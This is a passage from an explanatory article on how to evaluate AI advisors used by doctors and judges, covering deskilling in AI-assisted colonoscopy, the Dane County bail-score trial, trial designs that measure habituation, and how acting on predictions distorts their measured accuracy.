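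There are further reasons for caution. This kind of AI usually raises detection, but detection with the AI on was lower than before the AI was introduced. The difference could be due to chance or to a change in patients or workload that lowered detection on all days. The fall in detection without the AI was also much larger among the five female doctors (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than among the 14 male doctors (from 25.2% to 22.4%), and an unusually high starting rate often falls back by itself. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, although these are too rare for the study to rule out a modest decline.

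A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in polyp detection after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. This group's increase from the first phase to the last almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

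This is only moderately reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI also hadn't helped them find more polyps, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors had gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some deskilling. Training with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better later results among doctors trained with AI, but it studied only six.

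The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues measured unassisted skill after the AI was removed, but the Polish study measured it while doctors were still using AI on other days. Doctors may pay less attention on the days without AI and recover once they know they will no longer have it.

If regular use of AI makes doctors worse at working without it, many trials have overestimated how much the AI helps, because they compared doctors' examinations with and without AI after the doctors were already used to having it. In the Polish clinics, detection with the AI on was 2.9 percentage points higher than with it off, but 3.1 points lower than before the clinics introduced it.

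## How should a trial be run when participants adapt to the advisor?

If people change how they use an advisor as they gain experience, advice on one case can affect their decisions on later cases. A trial that treats each case as a separate test may therefore produce a wrong estimate of the effects of regular use.

### The Dane County bail trial

People who are still in jail after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, soon appear before a court official, who sets the terms of their release. The official can require a signature bond, with nothing to pay up front, or cash bail, which must be deposited before release. The advisor in the county's trial was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses a person's age, charges and criminal record to score the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violent crime. A local formula turns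 the scores and flag into a recommendation.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and recommendation only for even-numbered cases (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that only one judge took part. But the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), refers to "Commissioners", so more than one judge may have taken part over the full 30 months.

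The printout changed decisions only modestly. In the first year's data, covering 1,891 people, the judge gave signature bonds in 75% of cases without the printout and 74% with it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. Over the whole trial, Griffin and colleagues found larger shifts for some groups. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, for example, 58% received signature bonds without the printout and 45% with it. New arrests, missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly.

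All these figures are for officials who saw the scores in about half of their hearings. In December 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the county would start printing the scores for every eligible defendant in custody. The county therefore needed to know the effect of showing the scores every time, which the trial measured only if judges respond to a printout the same way whether it appears in half of their hearings or all of them.

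### Interference between cases

The usual analysis of such a trial assumes that there is no *interference*, meaning that showing advice on one case does not affect the decision on another. Imai and colleagues consider this reasonable because they counted only each person's first arrest. That prevents a person's earlier hearing from affecting a later one, but the same judge still hears one case after another, so advice on one case could affect the judge's decisions on later ones.

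A typical session in Dane County dealt with 20 to 40 people, at three to seven minutes each (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). A judge would therefore have switched between having a printout and not having one many times in an afternoon. Raji and Liu argue that people prefer to decide such cases consistently. A judge might ignore the printouts, or notice patterns in them and apply those patterns to people whose scores were hidden.

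Raji and Liu model three ways in which a judge's *responsiveness*, the chance of following a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected, could depend on earlier cases. In their first model, it rises with the share of earlier cases that came with advice:

responsiveness = *b* + *a* × share of earlier cases with advice

Suppose *b* is 0.2, *a* is 0.4, and following every recommendation would raise the rate of cash bail by 10 percentage points. A judge who sees the printout in half the hearings has a responsiveness of 0.4, so the printout raises the rate by 4 points. A judge who sees it in every hearing has a responsiveness of 0.6, so it raises the rate by 6 points. A trial that shows the printout in half the hearings would therefore underestimate the effect of full use by 2 points.

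A trial can also overestimate how much judges would respond to high-risk warnings in full use. A judge may have a limited capacity to act on warnings, and so take each one less seriously as they become more common. A trial that hides half of the warnings makes them rarer than they would be in full use. The same overestimate can occur if judges lose trust with every error they see, because the trial also hides half of the errors. But judges can only lose trust this way if they find out about the errors, and a judge who sets cash bail never learns what the person would have done on a signature bond.

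Raji and Liu applied these models to the Dane County data with simulated judges. Changing how they divided the printouts among the judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The data include only 154 non-white women, so the tenfold change may partly reflect a small and imprecise starting estimate. Because the judges' behaviour was assumed rather than observed, the simulation shows how far an estimate could be wrong but not whether the Dane County estimate is wrong.

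Imai and colleagues tested for interference and found none. But Raji and Liu point out that the test reshuffles the order of the cases while still showing advice on half of them. After enough cases, the judge has seen advice on about half of them regardless of the order. The test might detect that advice on one case affects the next decision, but it can't detect an effect of seeing advice half of the time instead of always.

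### Four effects instead of one

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) propose that trials estimate four effects. Each effect compares decisions made at the same time, *t*, by people with different histories. Suppose a trial of a diagnostic advisor produced these results in its sixth month.

| Advice in earlier months | Advice now | Symbol | Right decisions |
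|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | Y(0,0) | 70% |
| Never | Yes | Y(0,1) | 80% |
| Always | Yes | Y(1,1) | 76% |
| Always | No | Y(1,0) | 66% |

The four effects are:

- *Global effect*, τ = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = +6 points. This is the difference between always having advice and never having it, and it is what a hospital needs to know before it introduces an advisor everywhere.
- *Immediate effect*, δ = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = +10 points. This is the effect of advice on someone who receives it for the first time.
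- *Habituation effect*, Δ = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) = −4 points. This is the difference between being assisted after long exposure and being assisted for the first time.
- *Skilling effect*, λ = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) = −4 points. This is the change in unassisted decisions caused by earlier use, and a negative value means deskilling.

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, τ = δ + Δ, so here it is 10 − 4 = 6.

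A hospital that switched the advice on and off for its experienced users would compare 76% with 66% and overstate the global effect by 4 points. Comparing the Polish clinics' days with and without AI could mislead in the same way.

The signs of the two effects suggest what to do next. If the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect positive, people make worse decisions at first and improve as they learn to use the advisor. Wang and Baiocchi recommend realistic training before anyone uses it on real cases, or an interface that is easier to learn. If the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect negative, as in the table, the benefit fades. People may have started to accept all the advice or to ignore it all. The two effects can't show which, but interviews could help. The remedy might be further training or showing advice only where it is most useful.

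When both effects are positive, a short trial will underestimate the benefit. When both are negative, the advisor does harm from the start, and the harm grows with practice.

Separating the effects also helps to explain changes over time. Habituation is zero on the first day, so the change in the global effect since then is

τ_t − τ_1 = (δ_t − δ_1) + Δ_t

Suppose an advisor's benefit doubles between summer and winter. If this is because winter patients are harder to diagnose, the advice would also help a newcomer more in winter than in summer, and the term in brackets would be positive. If a newcomer gains no more in winter than in summer, the increase comes from habituation.

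Few trials measure adaptation. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which people made repeated decisions with an algorithm's help. Only 51 of the trials (19%) examined whether the effect changed with exposure or persisted after the advice stopped. An AI tool did the search and the first round of data extraction, then a researcher checked its work and corrected this classification for 36 trials. The exact count is therefore uncertain, but only many more errors would change the conclusion that most trials did not examine adaptation.

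### How much a trial can miss

Wang and Baiocchi calculate how wrong a trial can be if it shows advice on a random selection of cases. In one of their models, people develop *automation bias*, meaning they agree more and more with the advisor, whether or not it is right.

Suppose a doctor makes yes-or-no decisions and the advice is right 80% of the time. Without seeing the advice, the doctor makes the recommended decision in 60% of cases. Seeing it raises this to 70% at first and to 90% after full exposure. Because the doctor can't tell good advice from bad, a doctor who agrees with the advice 60% of the time is right in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% of cases.

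| Doctor's exposure to advice | Agreement with the advice | Right decisions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sees it | 60% | 56% | – |
| Sees it for the first time | 70% | 62% | 6 points |
| Has long seen it on half of cases | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Has long seen it on every case | 90% | 74% | 18 points |

The third row counts only cases where the doctor sees the advice. On the other cases, the doctor is still right 56% of the time, because the model has no skilling effect. A long trial that shows advice on a random half of cases would therefore measure a gain of 12 points (68% against 56%), while full use would bring a gain of 18 points.

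The model's general formula for a very long trial gives the same answer. If *p* is the share of cases with advice, μ is the advisor's accuracy and β is the extra agreement at full exposure,

bias = −(1 − *p*)(2μ − 1)β = −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.06

The minus sign means that the trial underestimates the gain, here by 6 points.

A trial of ordinary length would underestimate the gain by more. The median trial in the review had 28 decisions per person. Suppose exposure builds up gradually, so that after each case the doctor's exposure is 90% of its previous level, plus 10 percentage points if that case came with advice. After 28 decisions, a trial that shows advice on half of cases would estimate a gain of about 10 points. Full use would have produced an average gain of 14 points over those decisions and would eventually produce 18. Giving some doctors advice on every case and others none would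 remove the gap between 10 and 14. Closing the gap between 14 and 18 takes a longer trial, though measuring the gain on the last decision alone would already give 17.

The size and direction of the error depend on how people adapt. The next table uses the same advisor and the same first response but varies how the doctor adapts with experience, with an adaptation strength of 0.2 in every row. In the second row, the doctor agrees less after seeing more errors (alert fatigue). In the third, the doctor learns to agree more with correct advice and less with wrong advice.

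| How the doctor adapts | Long-run gain from full use | Estimate if half of cases have advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees more with all advice | 18 points | 12 points |
| Agrees less after seeing errors | 3.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Learns which advice to follow | 26 points | 16 points |

If researchers don't know how participants will adapt, they can't correct the estimate afterwards by adding a fixed amount, because they don't know whether the estimate is too high or too low.

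### Starting and stopping advice at different times

Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* trial to estimate all four effects. Some people always receive advice, some never do, some start partway through and others stop partway through. Medical researchers already use *stepped wedge* trials, in which groups start a treatment at different times. "Double" refers to the added groups that stop.

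The table shows a trial with four periods. The last column divides 200 doctors using a formula that Wang and Baiocchi derive to minimize the worst-case total error across the four estimates.

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | – | – | 36 |
| Always | advice | advice | advice | advice | 30 |
| Start in 2 | – | advice | advice | advice | 24 |
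| Start in 3 | – | – | advice | advice | 25 |
| Start in 4 | – | – | – | advice | 29 |
| Stop in 2 | advice | – | – | – | 17 |
| Stop in 3 | advice | advice | – | – | 18 |
| Stop in 4 | advice | advice | advice | – | 21 |

In period 3, 51 doctors have had advice in every period so far (the "always" group and those who will stop in period 4), and 65 have had none (the "never" group and those who will start in period 4). Another 25 have just started getting advice, and 18 have just stopped. Comparing the 51 with the 65 gives the global effect, and comparing the 25 with the 65 gives the immediate effect. Comparing the 51 with the 25 gives the habituation effect, and comparing the 18 with the 65 gives the skilling effect.

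These groups are small, so if each doctor makes one decision per period and about 70% of decisions are right, the margin of error for the skilling effect in period 3 is about 24 percentage points either way. Averaging over periods or collecting more decisions in each would reduce it. But a doctor who makes 50 decisions in the first period with advice is no longer new to it by the end, so long periods mix the immediate effect of advice with the effect of experience using it.

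Doctors may also resist losing the advice halfway through the trial. Programmers in METR's study withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and doctors who lose the advice could similarly pass difficult patients to colleagues who still have it.

### Choosing between the designs

A simpler solution is to randomly assign each person to receive advice either always or never. If people don't influence each other, this gives an unbiased estimate of the global effect throughout the trial. It also needs fewer people than the double wedge for the same precision, because everyone contributes to that estimate in every period. In the double-wedge trial with 200 doctors, only 159 contribute in period 2 and 66 in period 4. But after the first decision, the simpler design can't separate the immediate effect from habituation, and it can't measure skilling at all.

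Randomising case by case is usually the most precise method, because each doctor's assisted decisions can be compared with the same doctor's unassisted ones. Differences in skill between doctors then matter much less. In a small trial, this extra precision can outweigh the bias. Wang and Baiocchi compared the typical error of the two designs, counting both bias and chance, when researchers want the average global effect. With growing automation bias, the double wedge had the smaller error only above roughly these numbers of people:

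| Extra agreement at full exposure | People needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 3,678 |
| 10 points | 833 |
| 20 points | 175 |

When people instead learned which advice to follow, the double wedge had the smaller error above about 1,247 people at the weakest level of adaptation, above about 260 at the middle level, and at every size tested at the strongest level. With alert fatigue, it had the smaller error only at the strongest level, and only above about 5,827 people. The median trial in the review had 89 people.

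By this standard, most researchers would do better to randomise case by case, at least if adaptation is weak or moderate. But the standard is incomplete, because a confidence interval shows readers the likely size of the chance error but not the bias. A hospital that reads "12 points, give or take 3" can't tell that the true figure is 18. Randomising by case also can't estimate habituation and skilling separately without strong assumptions about how people adapt.

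Randomising whole people is a reasonable compromise for a hospital that has few doctors and mainly wants to know whether to buy the advisor. The double wedge makes more sense for a large health system that has reason to expect deskilling or fading attention. A court with only one judge can't randomise whole people, so it would have to join other courts in a larger trial. Raji and Liu likewise recommend trials with several judges, in which researchers vary how much advice each judge sees.

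### Running the advisor silently

Researchers also need to know what the advisor would have recommended in the cases where they hid its advice. Silent deployment records this by running the advisor on every case and storing its output. In Dane County, staff calculated the PSA for odd-numbered cases too, so researchers know how often the judge made the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation.

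Before starting a trial, a hospital can use a silent run to count how many alarms the advisor would raise per shift, which matters if staff can respond to only a limited number. It can also check how often the advice differs from what doctors decide by themselves. If the two differ in only 5% of cases, and doctors never abandon a decision because the advisor agrees with it, the advice can directly change at most 5% of decisions. A trial would then need many cases to detect any benefit.

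A silent run can't show how people would respond to the advice. Hiding the advice on some cases mid-trial differs from a silent run before anyone has seen the advisor, because the doctor may already have adapted to it. Silent runs suit an advisor that works from existing records better than a chatbot. A hidden chatbot can't hold a realistic conversation, because its second reply depends on what the user writes after reading the first.

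### Comparing the person, the AI and both

Even a well-designed trial may not reveal which decisions were right. The Dane County data showed how people behaved on signature bonds, but not how those with cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a lender. If loan officers approved a loan that an AI would have refused, the repayment record shows who was right, but there is no such record for a loan they refused and the AI would have approved.

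Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a way to compare a person alone, an AI alone and the two together despite these gaps. They count cash bail as the right decision for someone who would have missed a court date or committed a new offence on a signature bond, and a signature bond as the right decision for everyone else. One kind of mistake is giving a signature bond to someone who goes on to miss court or reoffend, which the county can count. The other is requiring cash bail from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond, which the county can't observe.

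Randomisation solves part of the problem. On average, the groups with and without the printout contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If more of them receive signature bonds in one group, fewer of them must have received cash bail there. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in hidden mistakes without knowing the number in either group:

change in error rate = change in (signature bond and misconduct) − change in (signature bond and good conduct)

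The first-year figures that Imai and colleagues published for new criminal activity show how this works.

| Per 1,000 people | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then new criminal activity | 224 | 213 |
| Signature bond, no new criminal activity | 524 | 531 |

With the printout, there were 11 fewer visible mistakes. Seven more well-behaved people received signature bonds, so about seven fewer must have received cash bail unnecessarily. The error rate fell by nearly 2 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data and a more refined method, also found no significant improvement in any outcome.

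The AI alone is harder to assess, because nobody let the PSA make decisions. Where its recommendation matched the judge's decision, the two were right or wrong together. Where it recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, we know what the person did. But in 89 cases (9.4%) without the printout, the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, so we don't know what the person would have done on a signature bond. The PSA was wrong in each of these cases where the person would have misbehaved, so its errors among them could number anywhere from 0 to 89.

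Each of these cases can move the difference in error rates by one case in either direction, so on this group's data alone the difference could lie anywhere in a range about 19 points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by also using outcomes from the group with the printout. The range is narrower for an AI that rarely recommends leniency where the judge was strict.

The results favoured the judge. The PSA alone would have set cash bail for more people who didn't need it, and for violent crime its overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's. The comparison depends on how much harm each mistake does. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judge only if setting cash bail unnecessarily is at least 1.63 times as bad as giving a signature bond to someone who then fails to appear. For violent crime, the threshold is only 0.35.

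The method works for any AI whose recommendations researchers can compute afterwards. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, a language model from 2024, the same facts that the PSA uses and asked it to decide. Like the PSA, it would have set cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. This is weak evidence about current models, and the judge had more information than Llama 3, including a police officer's sworn account of the incident.

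They also looked for cases where the printout would help. For new criminal activity, their best rule was to show it only when all the risk measures were high, which would have reduced the error rate by just 1 percentage point.

Two assumptions limit these conclusions. The definition of a right decision ignores whether cash bail would have prevented the misconduct. Griffin and colleagues estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of people arrested in Dane County, so many of the decisions that count as right may have had no effect. The method also assumes no interference, meaning that showing a judge the scores in one case doesn't affect their decisions in others, but the same judges heard cases with and without the scores in a single afternoon. In principle, researchers could apply the same calculation to a trial that randomises judges rather than cases, provided each judge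 receives a similar mix of cases.

### Colleagues who talk and advisors that change

Wang and Baiocchi assume that advice to one person doesn't affect another person's decisions. But doctors talk to each other, and someone who has never used an advisor may hear that it is unreliable. Doctors also compete for resources, so if an advisor leads one doctor to send more patients to intensive care, a colleague without it may find no beds left. Researchers can reduce these effects by assigning whole departments or hospitals to each group. The double wedge with four periods would then need at least eight hospitals, one for each group, and many more for precise estimates.

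The method also requires the advisor to stay the same throughout the trial. If the developer updates it in period 3, it may make mistakes on different cases, and researchers can't tell whether users have become careless or are following habits that suited the old version.

The models of adaptation cover yes-or-no decisions with a single recommended answer. A chatbot writes long replies that depend on the question, and it may remember what a user prefers. The user and the chatbot adapt to each other, and Wang and Baiocchi leave measuring this mutual adaptation to future work. A researcher could fix the model version and switch off its memory during a trial, but the results might not apply to the product people use at home.

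## What if acting on the advice changes the outcome it predicted?

An advisor's measured accuracy can depend on how people respond to its advice, even if neither the advisor nor its users change. For example, if a doctor acts on a correct alarm and the patient recovers, the record shows a false alarm.

Suppose that 60% of the patients an alarm flags would deteriorate without treatment. Call this share *p*. The staff act on a share *r* of the flags, and acting prevents a share *e* of the deteriorations, here half. The hit rate, meaning the share of flagged patients who go on to deteriorate, is then

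observed hit rate = *p* × (1 − *r* × *e*)

If the staff act on 20% of the flags, the hit rate is 0.6 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 54%. If they act on 90%, it is 33%. The alarm is equally good at finding patients at risk in both cases. It looks worse in the second because the staff act on more of its flags, which prevents 27 deteriorations per 100 flags instead of 6.

Real values of *r* vary a lot. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-warning system at two Duke University hospitals that produced 175,357 alerts in a year, 86% of which nurses ignored. For a readmission model at Duke, staff could arrange help for only about 25% of the flagged patients. With these values of *r*, our alarm would have hit rates of 56% and 53%, so its records would be only slightly misleading. Records are most distorted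 for the alarms that people follow most.

In principle, a hospital could correct the 33% hit rate by dividing it by (1 − *re*), which gives 33% / 0.55 = 60%, but it would need to know how well the treatment works. If it wrongly assumed that treatment prevents 30% of deteriorations, it would estimate *p* at 45%, and if it assumed 70%, it would get 89%. The formula also assumes that staff act equally often on true and false alarms. If they are good at spotting the patients in danger, and so act more often on true alarms, the hit rate will fall further.

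Retraining the alarm on these records can undo its benefit. Suppose it sounds only when the estimated risk is above 50%. The retrained version estimates such patients' risk at 33% and stops flagging them. The staff then stop treating them, and the share who deteriorate returns to 60%. Retraining again would bring the alarm back, and the cycle would repeat. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) includes a simulation in which a retrained model underestimates the risk because the previous version worked.

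### Predictions that make themselves true

The alarm's predictions are *self-defeating*, because acting on them makes them less likely to come true. Predictions can also be *self-fulfilling*, meaning that acting on them makes them more likely to come true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because its model predicts a default. The higher payments then make a default more likely.

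*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and risky, so a hospital decides not to offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. The hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. When the hospital retrains the model on records from 2020 to 2025, the predicted chance for such patients falls to 0%.

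Suppose that 9 in 100 of these patients survive when the hospital offers ECMO and none survive when it doesn't. The prediction that such a patient will die is right 91% of the time while the hospital offers ECMO and 100% of the time after it stops. The model's accuracy rises by 9 points because nine more patients in every 100 die. If ECMO later improved, the hospital couldn't see the benefit to these patients in its records, because none of them would be receiving it.

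Whether a prediction defeats or fulfils itself depends on what people do with it. A poor prognosis leads some doctors to treat more aggressively and others to stop. The Manchester score is intended to prompt the second response. Doctors use it to avoid overtreating people with small-cell lung cancer who are likely to do badly.

### Can a published forecast be correct?

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace this problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasts invalidate themselves by changing what people do. In 1954, Herbert Simon answered that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for the public's reaction and publish a prediction that still comes true. He was writing about election forecasts, which may lead voters to back the likely winner or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social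 Events*, made the same argument about prices.

Let *R*(*P*) be the outcome that follows if someone publishes the forecast *P*. A correct public forecast is a number *P*\* for which

*R*(*P*\*) = *P*\*

Such a number exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For example, a vote share forecast of 0% can't be higher than the result, and a forecast of 100% can't be lower. As the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, it must therefore equal the result at some point.

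Suppose the hospital publishes each patient's risk, and staff treat the patient with a probability equal to that figure. For patients whose untreated risk is 60%, the outcome is *R*(*P*) = 0.6 × (1 − 0.5*P*), and the correct forecast is about 46%. If the hospital publishes 46%, staff treat 46% of these patients, and 46% deteriorate. With the earlier alarm, which sounds only above 50%, no correct forecast exists. If staff act on 90% of flags, any figure above 50% leads to an outcome of 33%, while a figure of 50% or less leads to 60%. This jump at the threshold violates the continuity condition.

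Even when a correct forecast exists, forecasters may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters would need to know the whole reaction *R*, including how much people will believe them. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist in a more general model of an economy unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

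A hospital may also provide better care if it publishes a less accurate figure. If it published the untreated risk of 60%, staff would treat more patients, and 42% would deteriorate instead of 46%. Publishing the 60% figure is honest if the hospital labels it as the risk without treatment.

### Stable models and best models

Perdomo and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning in 2020. They define a model's *performative risk* as its average error on the cases that arise when it is in use. They distinguish two goals. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average error on the cases that arise while the first is in use, so retraining on those cases leaves it unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

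The difference shows up in a simple example based on theirs. Imagine two equally large groups of borrowers, of whom 70% and 30% would default if the bank made no predictions. The model predicts a default rate of 50% + θ for the first group and 50% − θ for the second. The predictions partly fulfil themselves, so the actual rates are 50% plus or minus (μ + εθ), where μ is 0.2 and ε, the strength of the effect, is also 0.2. Perdomo and colleagues show that

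stable model: θ = μ / (1 − ε) = 0.25

optimal model: θ = μ / (1 − 2ε) = 0.33

| Model | Predicted defaults, riskier group | Actual defaults, riskier group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before anyone used predictions | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining the first model would give predictions of 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually 75%. The optimal model, meaning the one with the lowest error, exaggerates. Its error is lower because exaggerating pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict. Exaggerating also makes more of the riskier group default, so the optimal model may be bad for the people concerned.

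Retraining doesn't always converge on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. The hospital alarm with a 50% threshold violates the second condition. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, add that a stable model can be far from optimal. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that an optimal model is also harder to recognise than a stable one, because checking optimality requires knowing how every alternative would perform on the data it would itself produce, whereas checking stability requires only the data that one model produces.

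Good calibration after publication doesn't solve the problem either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can be calibrated on the outcomes it helps to cause and still have the highest possible performative risk. If an event happens with whatever probability a forecaster publishes, forecasts of 50% and 100% are both perfectly calibrated, but the 50% forecast is no better than a coin toss, while the 100% forecast is always right.

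These effects also make it harder to learn from a pilot. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a German employment agency that tests a model in Bavaria and sends the people the model flags to job training. They prove upper limits on the model's error in the rest of the country, but these limits become looser as more people's outcomes respond to the predictions. The agency must therefore trade off helping people in the pilot against learning from them. The limits describe the worst case, so the actual error could be much smaller.

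### Better ranking, more deaths

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a harmful model can become better at ranking patients after it is deployed. In its example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all patients near the end of life and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the better prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

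Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy doesn't affect six-month survival for those with slow-growing tumours.

| Who receives radiotherapy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people have died within six months, and the model ranks patients better than before because withholding treatment widened the gap between the groups.

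Conversely, a useful alarm can score worse once people act on it. Suppose that without preventive treatment, 60 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients deteriorate, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. The hospital then treats all the high-risk patients, and only 30 of them deteriorate. The AUROC falls to 0.57, and a manager who looked only at that number might switch off an alarm that had prevented 30 deteriorations.

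Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in the AUROC indicates harm or benefit.

| Use of the model | Treatment before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients likely to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients likely to do badly | No one | Harm | Benefit |

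The AUROC on the original records makes no difference to these results, so even an excellent score before deployment doesn't rule out harm.

The table depends on strong assumptions: the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, the share of patients with that feature stays constant, and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Under these conditions, using the model changes treatment for only one group, so any change in the AUROC must come from that group.

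The last assumption often fails. Suppose doctors used to treat a random half of the patients in each group of the alarm example, and treatment prevents half of the deteriorations in either group. Then 45 high-risk and 15 low-risk patients deteriorated. If the hospital now treats all the high-risk patients and none of the others, 30 high-risk and 20 low-risk patients deteriorate, and the AUROC falls from 0.68 to 0.57. No row of the table covers this case, and the AUROC alone would not show that high-risk patients did better while low-risk patients did worse.

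Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, but they simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects. Using a model could cause harm while its AUROC improved, even without extreme treatment effects, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The simulations show that the problem doesn't require unusual conditions, but they don't show how often it occurs in hospitals. The researchers recommend the table only for judging past deployments that nobody evaluated properly at the time.

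### Calibrated before and after

A calibration check would have revealed a change in both examples. The cancer model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. The alarm predicted that 60% of high-risk patients would deteriorate, but only 30% did. A model can therefore be poorly calibrated after deployment whether its use harms patients or helps them.

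Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, meaning its predictions match the outcomes, then the outcomes in each group can't have changed. Either everyone receives the same treatment as before, or the treatment changed only for people on whom it has no effect. They conclude that such a model isn't useful for treatment decisions.

This conclusion is too strong if the treatment has harms that the predicted outcome doesn't include. Suppose the cancer centre had withheld radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours instead. Survival would have stayed at 60 and 40 and the model would have stayed perfectly calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that didn't help them.

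The proof also assumes that each prediction corresponds to one kind of patient. A real model may predict a 30% risk for many different kinds of patients. If using the model lowered the risk to 20% for half of them and raised it to 40% for the other half, the average would still be 30%. The model would look calibrated even though it had changed everyone's risk. A hospital can therefore treat unchanged calibration as a reason to ask whether the model has any effect, but it should also check subgroups and side effects.

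### Accuracy under a stated policy

The basic remedy is to state the treatment policy under which an accuracy figure holds. Suppose that before they had the alarm, doctors were already treating 30% of the patients it would have flagged.

| Policy | Flagged patients treated | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 60% |
| Usual care without the alarm | 30% | 51% |
| Care with the alarm | 90% | 33% |

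All three hit rates are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows a doctor how much danger an untreated patient is in. Boeken and colleagues recommend the second for a system that serves as an alarm, and call a model that estimates it a *baseline predictor*. The third measures what happens to patients now. The difference between the last two, 18 percentage points, is the benefit of introducing the alarm, which Boeken and colleagues call the *deployment effect*. Comparing 33% with 60% would overstate that benefit by including patients whom doctors would have treated anyway.

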